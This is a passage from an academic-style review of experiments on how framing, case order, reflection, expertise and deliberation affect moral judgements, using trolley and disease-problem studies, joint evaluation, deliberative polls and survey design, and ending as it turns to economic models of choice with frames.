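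Independence is a strong assumption. If the same 20% of people are vulnerable to every frame, adding more frames leaves the share at 20%. Frames can also have opposite effects, as when describing the outcome in terms of lives saved makes diverting the trolley more attractive and presenting the Footbridge case first makes it less so. With several frames, switching is also a weaker indication of how often someone is wrong. Three frames with two settings each can combine in eight ways. Someone whose verdict changes in only one of the eight combinations counts as a switcher, but might be wrong only one time in eight if the combinations are equally common. The objection is a good reason not to treat 20% as a ceiling, but does not provide a better number.

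### How much error is too much

Whether these figures refute or vindicate intuitionism depends on how much error is tolerable. McDonald and colleagues argue that this depends on the stakes. Some unreliability might not matter in a hypothetical case where a mistake would do little harm, but the same amount may be unacceptable when a mistake could break up a family or turn friends into enemies. Demaree-Cotton allows that moral beliefs, because they are so important, may need a higher standard than everyday beliefs about what one sees. But she thinks Sinnott-Armstrong must defend a standard that 80% reliability would fail.

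She also wonders whether the direction of the mistakes matters. In the trolley experiments, the order of the cases mainly makes people judge Switch more harshly. If frames only led people to condemn permissible acts, and never to accept wrong ones, their effect might be easier to tolerate. This is some comfort when refusing to act is harmless, but in Switch, refusing leaves five people to die. If someone ought to divert the trolley, being too cautious results in four more deaths than diverting it would.

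A standard that varies with the stakes would divide intuitions differently from either side's original position. A person could rely on intuition to decide whether a small favour calls for a thank-you note, but would need much more than intuition to decide whether to withdraw a patient's treatment. For the second decision, Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for independent confirmation is reasonable even if the switching share is well below 20%. But if that confirmation relies on other moral judgements, frames may have influenced those too.

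## What time, reflection and expertise change

Rawls wanted ethical theories to rest on considered judgements, which people make calmly and with care. This protects a theory from framing only if framing affects considered judgements less than first answers. Most framing experiments can't test this, because they record one answer from people with no training in ethics. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman therefore tested people who should be less affected by framing.

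### Two experiments on philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and people outside academia. Participants rated pairs of cases, including versions of Switch and Footbridge, on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". Judging Footbridge first makes people rate Switch more harshly, and so more likely to rate the two acts the same.

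| Rated the two acts the same | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements at least as much as anyone else's, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Results were similar for pairs of cases about moral luck, such as one in which a drunk driver hits a tree and one in which he hits a girl.

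At the end, participants said whether using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect says it is, and is a common justification for treating Footbridge as worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), 62% of philosophers who had started with Switch endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had started with Footbridge. When the moral luck cases also came in an order that encouraged the same kind of answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers are more skilled at finding principles to justify their verdicts on such cases than at using principles to reach them.

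Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a larger experiment with 497 philosophers, nearly all with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. To encourage reflection, the researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. All participants judged Switch and either a version of Footbridge or a case where a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. They then answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and the other about a nuclear accident. One of the two was worded as lives saved and the other as deaths.

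For the problem that came first, the wording had these effects:

| Chose the gamble | Worded as lives saved | Worded as deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Answers to the second problem shifted towards those people gave to the opposite wording when it came first, as if many participants had carried over their earlier choice. Philosophers showed this shift about as much as other academics.

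Order again had its largest effect on Switch. Participants rated it 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, with higher numbers meaning worse. Ratings of the trapdoor and Footbridge cases changed by half a point or less. Switch and Footbridge got the same rating from 24% of people when Switch came first and from 45% when Footbridge came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had a 95% chance of detecting even a small advantage for philosophers, and found no reliable one.

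Schwitzgebel and Cushman then checked whether some philosophers were less susceptible than others. Of the 497 philosophers, 77% knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. For framing effects the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. None of these groups was less affected by order or wording than the other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share rating the two trolley cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, while among the other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. These results make it unlikely that specialists do much better than other philosophers, but they are not good evidence that specialists do worse, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons on fairly small groups.

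A 2015 experiment did not reproduce the earlier finding that the order of cases changes which principles philosophers endorse. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who started with one of the other cases. The experiment was not an exact repeat, because participants had also judged the disease-type problems before they reached the question, and half had been told to reflect. Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is now much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

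### Whether 15 seconds is enough

Rawls had in mind judgements that may follow a long inquiry, and 15 seconds is far too short for one. The participants did take longer than required. The reflection group's median time was 98 seconds for the first trolley case, compared with 49 in the other group, and 77 seconds for the first disease-type problem, compared with 45.

The participants told to reflect seem to have used the time to do so. They judged pushing or dropping the man more harshly, and 39% of them rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. Reflection changed some verdicts but did not make them depend less on order or wording.

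Even so, participants who spend a minute and a half alone with a case lack much of what normally helps people think. Nobody gave them a new argument or disagreed with them. They saw each problem in only one wording, and nobody checked whether they had tried to imagine another. The experiment is good evidence that telling people to think harder is not enough. It provides little evidence about people who spend weeks on a problem, although many of the philosophers had presumably already done so.

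### The expertise defence

According to the expertise defence, framing experiments on lay people don't threaten philosophers' intuitions, just as ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinity give no reason to distrust mathematicians. Most philosophers find the general idea plausible. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that, of 4,087 philosophers surveyed in 96 countries, the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training contributes to it.

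Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be better than other people's, not just different. Critics doubt that training could make them better, because philosophers rarely get the clear feedback that a chess player gets from losing a game. A philosopher who misjudges Footbridge may never find out. There is evidence that philosophers are unusually good at puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students are good at evaluating arguments, but neither skill seems to have helped them much here.

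The best-developed reply to the 2012 results, Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, starts by asking why the order of the cases affected philosophers at all. Those who have taught the trolley problem for years should already have an answer to it. They would naturally repeat that answer in a survey, so order should make no difference, even if their original intuition was badly distorted.

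Rini considers several explanations. Some participants may not have been real experts, or may have rushed through the survey without recognising the cases. Others may never have formed a view, and answered only because the form required it. Others may find the trolley problem so difficult that their view of it changes, and know that it does. None of these people would have been reporting a considered judgement. The order effect threatens the expertise defence only if it also occurs in philosophers who wrongly believe that their view is settled, and participants in the 2012 experiment were not asked whether they thought their views were settled.

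In the 2015 experiment, philosophers who said they had a stable opinion were as susceptible as the rest. This answers much of Rini's objection, but not all of it. Participants described their opinions as stable only after they had judged the cases, and the group was small enough that a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Rini also argues that only a minority of philosophers were affected. She infers this from the difference between the groups, which was 42 percentage points for the doctrine of double effect. But that difference gives only the minimum share who were affected, and the actual share could in principle be as high as 98%.

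A settled answer may also reflect the order in which someone first met the cases. The philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested in 2008 that most moral philosophers accept diverting the trolley in Loop because they first met the case in Judith Thomson's work, alongside Switch. When he taught a similar looping case straight after Footbridge, most of the students who gave an opinion thought that killing the man was wrong. Schwitzgebel reports that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions. That is weak evidence against Otsuka's suggestion, since an author may have first met a case long before writing the paper.

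In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends philosophers on different grounds. He argues that their expertise works only when they compare a case with related ones to test a particular theory, whereas a survey presents the case without the theory. He adds that philosophers reject some of their first verdicts because of independently supported principles, change others after criticism, and defer to specialists.

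This is a fair description of good philosophical practice, and no survey of individuals can test the part that depends on other people. But it makes reliability depend on what philosophers do with their intuitions afterwards, rather than on the intuitions themselves, and that also needs evidence. For example, if most critics learned the cases in the same order, their criticism may not correct the effect of that order.

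Experts might still resist influences other than order and the framing of the disease problem. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framings on moral philosophers and lay people. In one story, Carl can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman in its path. Participants rated whether Carl should make the noise, and the question mentioned either that the swimmers would be saved or that the fisherman would be killed.

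Across the five stories, the framing affected both lay people and philosophers. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The framing had its largest effect in the disease-type problem, the only story in which it clearly changed the philosophers' judgements. In the shark story, it clearly changed only the lay people's judgements, which Horvath and Wiegmann regard as a genuine advantage for the experts.

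That advantage is uncertain. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ, and one of the two researchers acknowledged that the lay people's result would no longer be significant after correcting for the five framings tested. Their study also casts doubt on Tobia and colleagues' earlier finding that changing "Jim" to "you" moves philosophers and lay people in opposite directions. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this change in either group, and another attempt to replicate the finding had also failed.

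Horvath and Wiegmann think that at most a piecemeal version of the expertise defence could hold, in which philosophers resist particular influences in particular circumstances. Only experiments could show which influences and which circumstances.

### Greene's dual-process account

The psychologist Joshua Greene has proposed that in dilemmas like these, a fast, emotional response leads people to reject pushing the man off the bridge, while slower, deliberate reasoning leads them to favour it because it saves more lives. In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the dilemma involved harming someone up close. In 2008 they gave people a distracting task during the dilemmas. This slowed verdicts in favour of sacrificing one person to save more, but not verdicts against, as one would expect if only the verdicts in favour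 needed effort. It did not make verdicts in favour any rarer.

If Greene's account is right, more time to think should lead more people to sacrifice the one. The reflection group in the 2015 experiment went the other way and judged pushing and dropping the man more harshly. This is not a direct test of the account, because the group's instructions asked for arguments on both sides.

Rehren and Blunden (2024) summarise the wider evidence in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*. Some studies find that people who tend to think reflectively are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while others find no link or mixed results. Rehren systematically reviewed experiments that encouraged people to reflect or made it harder for them, and found that most had no significant effect on moral judgement. A meta-analysis of the largest group of these experiments, corrected for publication bias,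 found no evidence that reflection makes people favour the sacrifice. Almost 80% of the published studies used dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others, so they leave open how reflection affects judgements about honesty or fairness.

In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested more directly whether people change their minds, by asking the same people twice. Participants first had to answer a dilemma quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They then saw the dilemma again and could take as long as they liked to give a final answer.

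Most people gave the same answer both times. In the great majority of cases where people ended up favouring the sacrifice, they had favoured it from the start. On Greene's account, they should often have rejected it at first and then changed their minds by reasoning. Bago and De Neys concluded that people have fast intuitions on both sides, and that the stronger one usually decides the answer. On this view, deliberation does less to produce the verdict than Greene thought, although it may still supply reasons for a verdict already reached.

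The result also weakens the assumption that considered judgements are a separate and better kind of judgement. If someone's final verdict is usually their first one, whatever influenced the first will usually influence the final one too. However, the method may exaggerate the agreement, because people who have just given an answer may want to stick to it, and nothing new happened between the two answers to make them reconsider.

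### When arguments change verdicts

People may need something to reflect on. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave participants a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and are not harmed. Some participants then read a strong argument that this was acceptable, based on the idea that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which were not a risk here. Others read a weak argument, that it increased love in the world. Some had to answer at once, and others had two minutes to think first.

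The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one only if they had the extra time. Two minutes is not much longer than participants spent on a case in the 2015 experiment, so time is probably not the main difference between the experiments. The participants in 2012 had an argument to evaluate, and the effect depended on how good it was. One experiment with one strange story can't show how often this happens, but it suggests how reflection could improve a judgement.

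Judging a particular case can also change the principles people hold. Zachary Horne and colleagues (2015) asked people about a principle of saving as many lives as possible, which most of them strongly endorsed. The researchers then gave them a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the act that would save the most lives. Afterwards people endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change was still there several hours later.

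This looks like good reasoning, since a principle that gives an unacceptable answer in one case needs revising or rejecting. But adjusting a principle to fit a case improves it only if the verdict on the case is sound. Schwitzgebel gave an unflattering account of philosophers who did much the same thing in 2012, when they fitted their view of double effect to their verdicts on cases. The order of the cases had partly determined what those philosophers thought of Switch, whereas nearly everyone rejected the act in Horne's dilemma.

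Arguments can have effects outside the laboratory too. In a study published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,143 university students to a class on the ethics of eating meat or on charitable giving. Students read an article and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charitable-giving group. The researchers also had campus food receipts for 495 students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other.

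This is the most impressive of the three results, because it concerns a real moral question and the class changed what students bought. Random assignment shows that the class caused the change, but not which part of the class did. The students might have been persuaded by the article's argument or influenced by what their classmates and teachers seemed to think.

### Consistency reasoning

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think that what they call consistency reasoning changes moral beliefs on a large scale. People who reason this way notice that they judge two cases differently although they can see no morally relevant difference between them, and they revise whichever judgement seems less tenable. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to eat dogs but not pigs may look for a relevant difference, fail to find one and stop eating pork.

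Kumar and Campbell's evidence that people reason from one case to another comes from three papers on order effects, including both by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They think people who condemn pushing the man and then consider turning the trolley in Switch see no relevant difference, so they condemn that too. On this view, order effects partly reflect reasoning. Schwitzgebel also thinks a wish to be consistent is part of the cause.

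Rehren and Blunden reply that order effects are poor evidence for the claim. None of the three papers was designed to test consistency reasoning, and psychologists have other explanations for the effects. People might carry over a causal picture from one case to the next, as Wiegmann and Waldmann propose, or treat the first case as evidence that bears more on some later cases than on others. The effects are also small, given that the theory is meant to explain how societies came to reject slavery. In the 2012 experiment, judging Footbridge first moved ratings of Switch by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Small changes could add up if they lasted and people used consistency reasoning often, but Rehren and Blunden know of no research that shows either.

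The pattern of order effects doesn't settle whether a wish for consistency explains them. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order effects in general follow the one-way pattern found with Switch and Footbridge. A wish for consistency would not by itself explain this, since people who approve of turning the trolley could be consistent by also approving of pushing the man. Kumar and Campbell can answer that approval of pushing is harder to defend, so people give up their approval of Switch instead. But the experiments don't let people who judge Switch first go back and change their answer after seeing Footbridge.

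Researchers could test whether people are reasoning from consistency by asking everyone about Switch again after they have judged both cases. If they are, those who started with Switch should now judge it more harshly, and the two groups should end up close together. If the first case only affects how people judge the next one, the groups may remain apart.

Even if consistency reasoning explains order effects, it doesn't make the resulting verdicts reliable. In the 2015 experiment, some people seem to have chosen a programme for the first problem because of its wording and then repeated the choice for the second, so the first problem's wording influenced both answers.

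### Telling a reasoned revision from a shift

When someone revises a judgement for a reason that bears on the case, the new judgement should hold if the case is reworded, because the reason still applies. It should also last until the person meets another relevant consideration. The week-to-week changes that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recorded often didn't last that long.

What people say about their own reasons is less useful. They can sincerely defend a verdict with a principle that played no part in producing it, as Schwitzgebel believes some philosophers did. An experiment needs to vary the reasons and see whether the verdicts follow. It could combine methods from the studies above:

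1. Give each person one wording of a problem at random, and record a first answer and how confident they are. Following Rini, let them say that they have no settled view.
2. Give some of them a sound argument, others an equally long argument with a clear logical flaw, and the rest only time to think. Use arguments on both sides of the question, so that agreement afterwards doesn't just reflect pressure in one direction.
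3. Ask for a final answer.
4. Ask again several weeks later, giving half of each group the other wording and half, for comparison, the same one.

If people are revising their answers for reasons, sound arguments should move them more than flawed ones, and the changes should persist under either wording. The gap between the two wordings should also shrink, because any good reason to prefer the sure programme applies under both. In the 2015 experiment, time to reflect did not shrink the gap. Rini suggests a similar long-term study of philosophers to look for those who change their answers while believing their views are stable.

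Passing all these tests would show that people respond to reasons, but not that their final judgements are correct. When a reader suggested warning philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel replied that their answers might then become stable without coming closer to the moral truth.

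## Asking the question so that the frame counts for less

Telling philosophers to think harder did not make their verdicts depend less on wording. Other researchers have changed how they ask the question, for example by showing both versions, putting options side by side or letting people discuss the issue first. These procedures often change people's verdicts, but it is harder to tell whether the new verdicts are better.

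### Showing people both versions

In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases online, rating each case on a six-point scale. The researchers regarded the two cases in each pair as morally equivalent, but participants gave them different ratings 62% of the time. Everyone then judged the cases again in one of three ways. The inconsistency score is the sum of the differences between the paired ratings, so it runs from 0 to 25.

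| Second round | Average score, first and second round | Average reduction per person |
|---|---|---|
| One case per screen, as before | 5.11 and 3.68 | 23% |
| Both cases on one screen | 5.10 and 2.98 | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen, after people saw their first answers and said whether they were consistent | 5.26 and 2.82 | 48% |

Seeing the cases together helped, but more than half of the 38% reduction also occurred when people just answered again. Random changes in their answers can't easily explain this, because they would have made some consistent pairs inconsistent and left the average score about the same. The further gain from asking people about their own consistency could be due to chance.

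Many conflicts remained. Among people who saw both cases on one screen, 25% of the inconsistent pairs stayed just as inconsistent, and only 52% became fully consistent. Some people said that their answers conflicted but still did not change them. Knobe's proposal that people have stable intuitions that contradict each other would explain this, but some participants may also have seen a moral difference that the researchers had overlooked.

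In politics, opponents often present the frame that the other side left out. In 2004 the political scientist James Druckman gave people problems modelled on the disease problem. Some participants also read the opposite wording, and others discussed the problem in groups where people had read different wordings. Both procedures greatly reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it. Discussion helped less when everyone in the group had read the same wording.

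*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Overall, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. In the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames, the effects were small. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars think.

When people see competing frames, a small effect could mean that they weighed both sides, but the two frames could also cancel out without anyone thinking hard about either. People might also fall back on party loyalty. Bechtel and colleagues ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration (*Reality Bites*, 2015), and voters responded to frames by moving closer to their own party's position, whichever side the frame favoured. Political frames also often emphasise different considerations, so someone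 who changes their mind may be responding to a reason.

### Judging options side by side

In joint evaluation, people see two options together, whereas in separate evaluation each person judges only one. Max Bazerman and colleagues published a study in 1994 that compared the two methods using job offers. One job paid $75,000 to the applicant and to everyone with similar qualifications. Another paid the applicant $85,000 and the others $95,000. People who saw the offers one at a time tended to rate the equal-pay offer higher, but those who saw them together tended to prefer the higher salary. The psychologist Christopher Hsee explains such reversals by how easily people can evaluate each feature on its own. People can easily recognise unfair treatment without a comparison, but they find it harder to tell whether $85,000 is a good salary.

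*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) applied joint evaluation to trolley cases. One group of participants could divert a runaway boxcar, killing one man to save three. Another could open a trapdoor and drop a man in front of the boxcar, killing him to save five. A third group faced both emergencies at once and could flip one switch or neither, but did not have time to flip both.

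| | Diverts the boxcar | Drops the man | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the diversion | 75.5% | – | 24.5% |
| Sees only the trapdoor | – | 41% | 59% |
| Sees both | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |

Some of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% is unsurprising, because anyone willing to do either act has good reason to save five people instead of three. But if the groups were alike, at least 34.5% of people (75.5 minus 41) would divert the boxcar but not drop the man. Those people would have chosen the diversion in the joint case if they had kept to their views, but only 18.1% of people chose it.

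Barak-Corren and colleagues think that people who see the cases together look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" favours dropping the man, and "do no harm" favours doing nothing. Only the doctrine of double effect favours the diversion, and few people can state it. If this explanation is right, joint evaluation favours principles that are easy to state, which are not necessarily the correct ones.

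Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, describe six studies, with 719 participants in total, in which the moral ranking of two killings depended on how the researchers asked about them. One killing was direct and violent but saved many people. The other happened indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and saved only a few. An earlier poster on the project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues 2023), gives these average ratings, with higher numbers meaning that the act was more right:

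| | Judged separately | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Direct killing that saves 100 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Indirect killing that saves 5 | 1.32 | 0.50 |

People who judged the killings separately clearly preferred the indirect one, and that preference disappeared when people saw the two together. The side-by-side ratings differ by only 0.09 points, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost 3, so these figures alone are weak evidence that people preferred the direct killing. The published paper reports a reversal in three studies, including one where the same people judged the acts both separately and together.

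### Choosing an option or naming a number

Landy and colleagues also varied how people answered. In a choice task, participants said which killing was more right. In a matching task, they filled in a missing number to make the two acts equally right. For example, someone might write that the direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as the indirect killing that saves 5. This implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is more right than that indirect killing.

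In the poster's results, people chose the direct killing as more right in 60% of pairs, but the numbers they filled in when matching implied that preference in 92%. Ratings were much closer to choices. The difference also appeared when the same students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, with 53% for choosing or rating and 86% for matching.

Every task describes the same two killings, with the same victims, methods and numbers of people saved. The kind of answer requested is therefore also a frame, and so is the choice to show one case or two. Researchers can't find a neutral procedure, because they have to show the options either separately or together and ask for some kind of answer. Matching also assumes that the violent killing would be as right as the other one if it saved enough lives. Someone who rejects that assumption has no suitable number to write.

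Joint evaluation can help people understand what a number means by giving them a comparison, which is a good reason to use it when the number matters and people would otherwise ignore it. But a comparison can also make a number dominate considerations that are harder to measure, such as the violence of an act. Whether to show options together therefore depends partly on which considerations the researcher thinks people are neglecting, and that is itself a value judgement.

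The same problem affects questions closer to real policy. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people which of two cancer programmes was more ethical to fund. One saved a larger share of patients, while the other spared patients a symptom such as joint pain or depression. People favoured the programme with the higher survival rate in 57% of pairs when they chose between the two, 62% when they rated both and 85% when they named the survival rate that would make the programmes equally ethical.

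In a second study, 138 students did the matching task and either the choice or the rating task, at least 13 days apart. They favoured the higher survival rate in 59% of pairs when matching and 44% when choosing or rating. Many more individual answers changed than this 15-point difference suggests. On average, about 29% switched towards survival in the matching task and 17% switched the other way, so the task or the passage of time may have affected nearly half the answers. Because no group did the same task twice, the study can't separate the two causes. Students who did better on a test of analytic thinking reversed in the predicted direction somewhat less often.

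In a third study, people rated the two kinds of programme about equally when they saw them one at a time, but rated the one with the higher survival rate about a point higher when they saw them together. Lemli and Landy excluded about half the participants from the main analysis for failing a simple practice question, but including them did not materially change the result.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

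Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know their own place in society. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman applied a version of this idea to particular dilemmas. In the Footbridge dilemma, participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people in danger and said what they would want to happen. They then answered the ordinary question about pushing the man.

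In seven experiments with 6,261 people, those who did this exercise first were more likely to favour the greater good in Footbridge, a medical dilemma, a policy on self-driving cars and a real choice between charities. Further experiments suggested that the effect came from thinking impartially, and not just from calculating probabilities or taking another person's perspective.

This could correct bias when people have something at stake. For example, a car buyer may want the car to protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. But people who judge Footbridge are not usually on the bridge or the tracks, so they have no personal stake for the veil to remove.

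The main objection to using a veil of ignorance is that the procedure already contains a moral view. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a one-in-six chance otherwise, so anyone who wants to live will want the push. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a person choosing from behind this kind of veil would maximise average welfare. Rawls did not let his choosers assume equal chances, and argued that they would protect the worst-off. The answer depends partly on how the veil is designed.

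A person who thinks it wrong to use a man's body without his consent can accept these odds and still condemn the push. Behind the veil, they answer a question about which outcome gives them the best chance of survival, and they no longer consider who may do what to whom. Defenders of the procedure can make the serious moral argument that an act is easier to justify if everyone affected would have agreed to it in advance, but they need to defend that claim.

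### Structured group discussion

In joint evaluation and behind the veil, each person still answers alone. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, a representative group of people discuss an issue before giving their final answers. It usually works like this:

1. The organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite the participants to a meeting, often over a weekend.
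2. They send participants a briefing document that people on different sides of the issue have checked for balance.
3. Participants discuss the issue in small, randomly assigned groups. A trained moderator encourages everyone to speak, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
4. Experts or politicians who disagree with one another answer these questions in front of all the participants.
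5. After discussing all the topics in this way, everyone privately answers the original survey again. The groups don't have to reach a common verdict.

The organisers often give the same surveys to a control group that doesn't attend, so they can separate the effect of the event from changes in public opinion.

In September 2019 the America in One Room poll brought more than 500 registered voters together in Texas to discuss five national issues. One proposal would have made undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live and work in the United States. Republican support for it fell from roughly four in five to two in five. Democrats became much less supportive of some ambitious spending proposals, such as giving every newborn a government savings bond. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that views had moved closer together across party lines among participants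 than in the control group.

The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the event changed people's opinions, but it can't show whether the facts, the arguments or being with other voters caused the change. It also doesn't show that wording matters less after discussion, because participants answer the same questions in the same words each time. To test that, the organisers would have to word the questions differently for some participants in both surveys and see whether the gap between their answers and everyone else's shrinks. Druckman's mixed groups come closer to such a test, though his discussions were much shorter.

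Discussion can also make opinions more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered small groups of residents from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and from the more conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the answers members gave privately. Psychologists call this group polarisation and attribute it partly to the arguments people hear, most of which support the side the group already favours, and partly to the wish to fit in.

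Mixed groups, balanced briefings and private answers should reduce both influences. In 2022, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and others analysed 21 deliberative polls and found no regular tendency for the small groups to become more extreme, or for socially advantaged members to pull the others towards their views. Fishkin invented the method, which is a reason for caution, but the analysis covers far more groups than the Colorado experiment. Polarisation therefore seems to depend on who takes part and how they talk.

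Other people can also help by noticing what we miss. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people in the United Kingdom, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people recognise inconsistencies in others' moral judgements better than in their own. According to a London School of Economics notice (2025), the researchers see this as a reason to ask others to scrutinise our moral views. Ordinary political conversation also seems to leave people better informed, as Amsalem and Nir (2019) concluded from 134 studies. But well-informed people can still disagree about how much a painful symptom matters compared with a higher chance of survival.

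### Which answers count as considered judgements

Philosophers who want to use public opinion in ethical theory have to decide how carefully considered an answer must be. On one view, an answer is more considered the better it has withstood relevant information, objections and comparison with alternatives. A quick online choice about whom a self-driving car should hit would score low, and a judgement after a well-moderated discussion would score much higher. Familiarity with the subject also helps, because people are more likely to have tested their views about caring for a sick relative than about trolley problems.

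On this view, an answer isn't more considered just because many people share it, since people may never question what everyone around them believes. Large surveys can still show how common a view is. Philosophers would treat respondents unfairly if they collected quick answers and then refined them on the public's behalf. Someone who learns that their judgement has an awkward implication might abandon the judgement or defend it, and an expert cannot know which without asking.

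In *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?*, Baderin (2017) gives a different reason to consult the public. She thinks philosophers' verdicts on cases are more likely to reflect principles they already hold, so the public's verdicts are a better test of those principles. Group deliberation may weaken this advantage, because people who have spent a weekend discussing principles may start to derive their verdicts from them. A researcher who wants both kinds of evidence could record verdicts before and after the discussion.

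In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for experiments on how to get better judgements from people, because developers train AI systems on human judgements. They proposed that people first stand in for AI systems in debates before a human judge, to find out which kinds of debate lead to good answers.

### Rewriting a survey question

Suppose a health ministry asks the public, "Should we fund a cancer treatment that saves 86% of patients?" The question mentions neither the deaths nor the severe joint pain that patients have during treatment. It also leaves out that the money could pay for a different programme, which would save 80% of patients and prevent the pain. The ministry could improve the question in stages:

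| Change | What it controls | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the whole result: "Of every 1,000 patients, 860 survive and 140 die. All have severe joint pain during treatment." | Readers don't have to work out the deaths or guess about the pain | Readers still can't tell whether 860 is a good result |
| Describe the other programme in the same way, and say that the budget covers only one | Readers have a comparison and know what they would give up | Seeing the programmes together may give survival more weight |
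| Randomly vary whether people see the programmes together or one at a time, and whether survivors or deaths come first | The ministry can measure how much the presentation matters | The results don't show which presentation leads to the best judgement |
| Tell people that a computer chose the order at random | People have less reason to see the order as a recommendation | Some will ignore the explanation |
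| Ask people to choose a programme and, separately, to name the number of survivors that would make the two equally worth funding. Allow "equally good", "no number" and "no settled view" | The ministry can identify ties and answers that depend on the task | The two tasks may still favour different programmes |
| Hold balanced discussions in mixed groups, then ask again in private | People hear facts and objections that they might have missed | The briefing and the moderator may influence people, and the whole group may overlook something |

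A veil of ignorance is of limited use here. All the patients in a programme face the same odds and the same pain, so imagining that one could be any of them mostly means asking which treatment one would want for oneself. The answer is relevant, but a person might accept a lot of pain for a slightly better chance of survival and still doubt that the ministry should make this choice for everyone.

Even after these changes, the ministry may not get one clear answer. If its results resembled those of Lemli and Landy's online participants, most answers would favour the more effective programme in every task, though the size of the majority would vary. If they resembled the students' results, most answers would favour one programme when people chose or rated and the other when they named a number. The ministry could then try to estimate a single preference from the conflicting answers, but it would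 be wrong to report either majority as what the public wants.

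## Calculating preferences from framed answers

If a ministry gets different majorities from two wordings of a question, it can't avoid the problem by asking again, because every version of the question needs some wording. Economists have a similar problem with shoppers and employees. They usually infer people's preferences from their choices, and call these revealed preferences. The inference fails when people's choices depend on which option comes first or which is the default. Economists have proposed several ways to calculate preferences from such choices, and the same methods can be applied to the disease problem.

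### Choice as a function of options and frame

In the standard theory, a choice depends only on the set A of options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, add a frame f, such as wording or advertising, and write c(A, f) for the option a person picks from A under f. In the disease problem, A contains the sure programme and the gamble, and f is the wording. A student who shows the usual framing effect has c(A, saved) = sure programme and c(A, deaths) = gamble.

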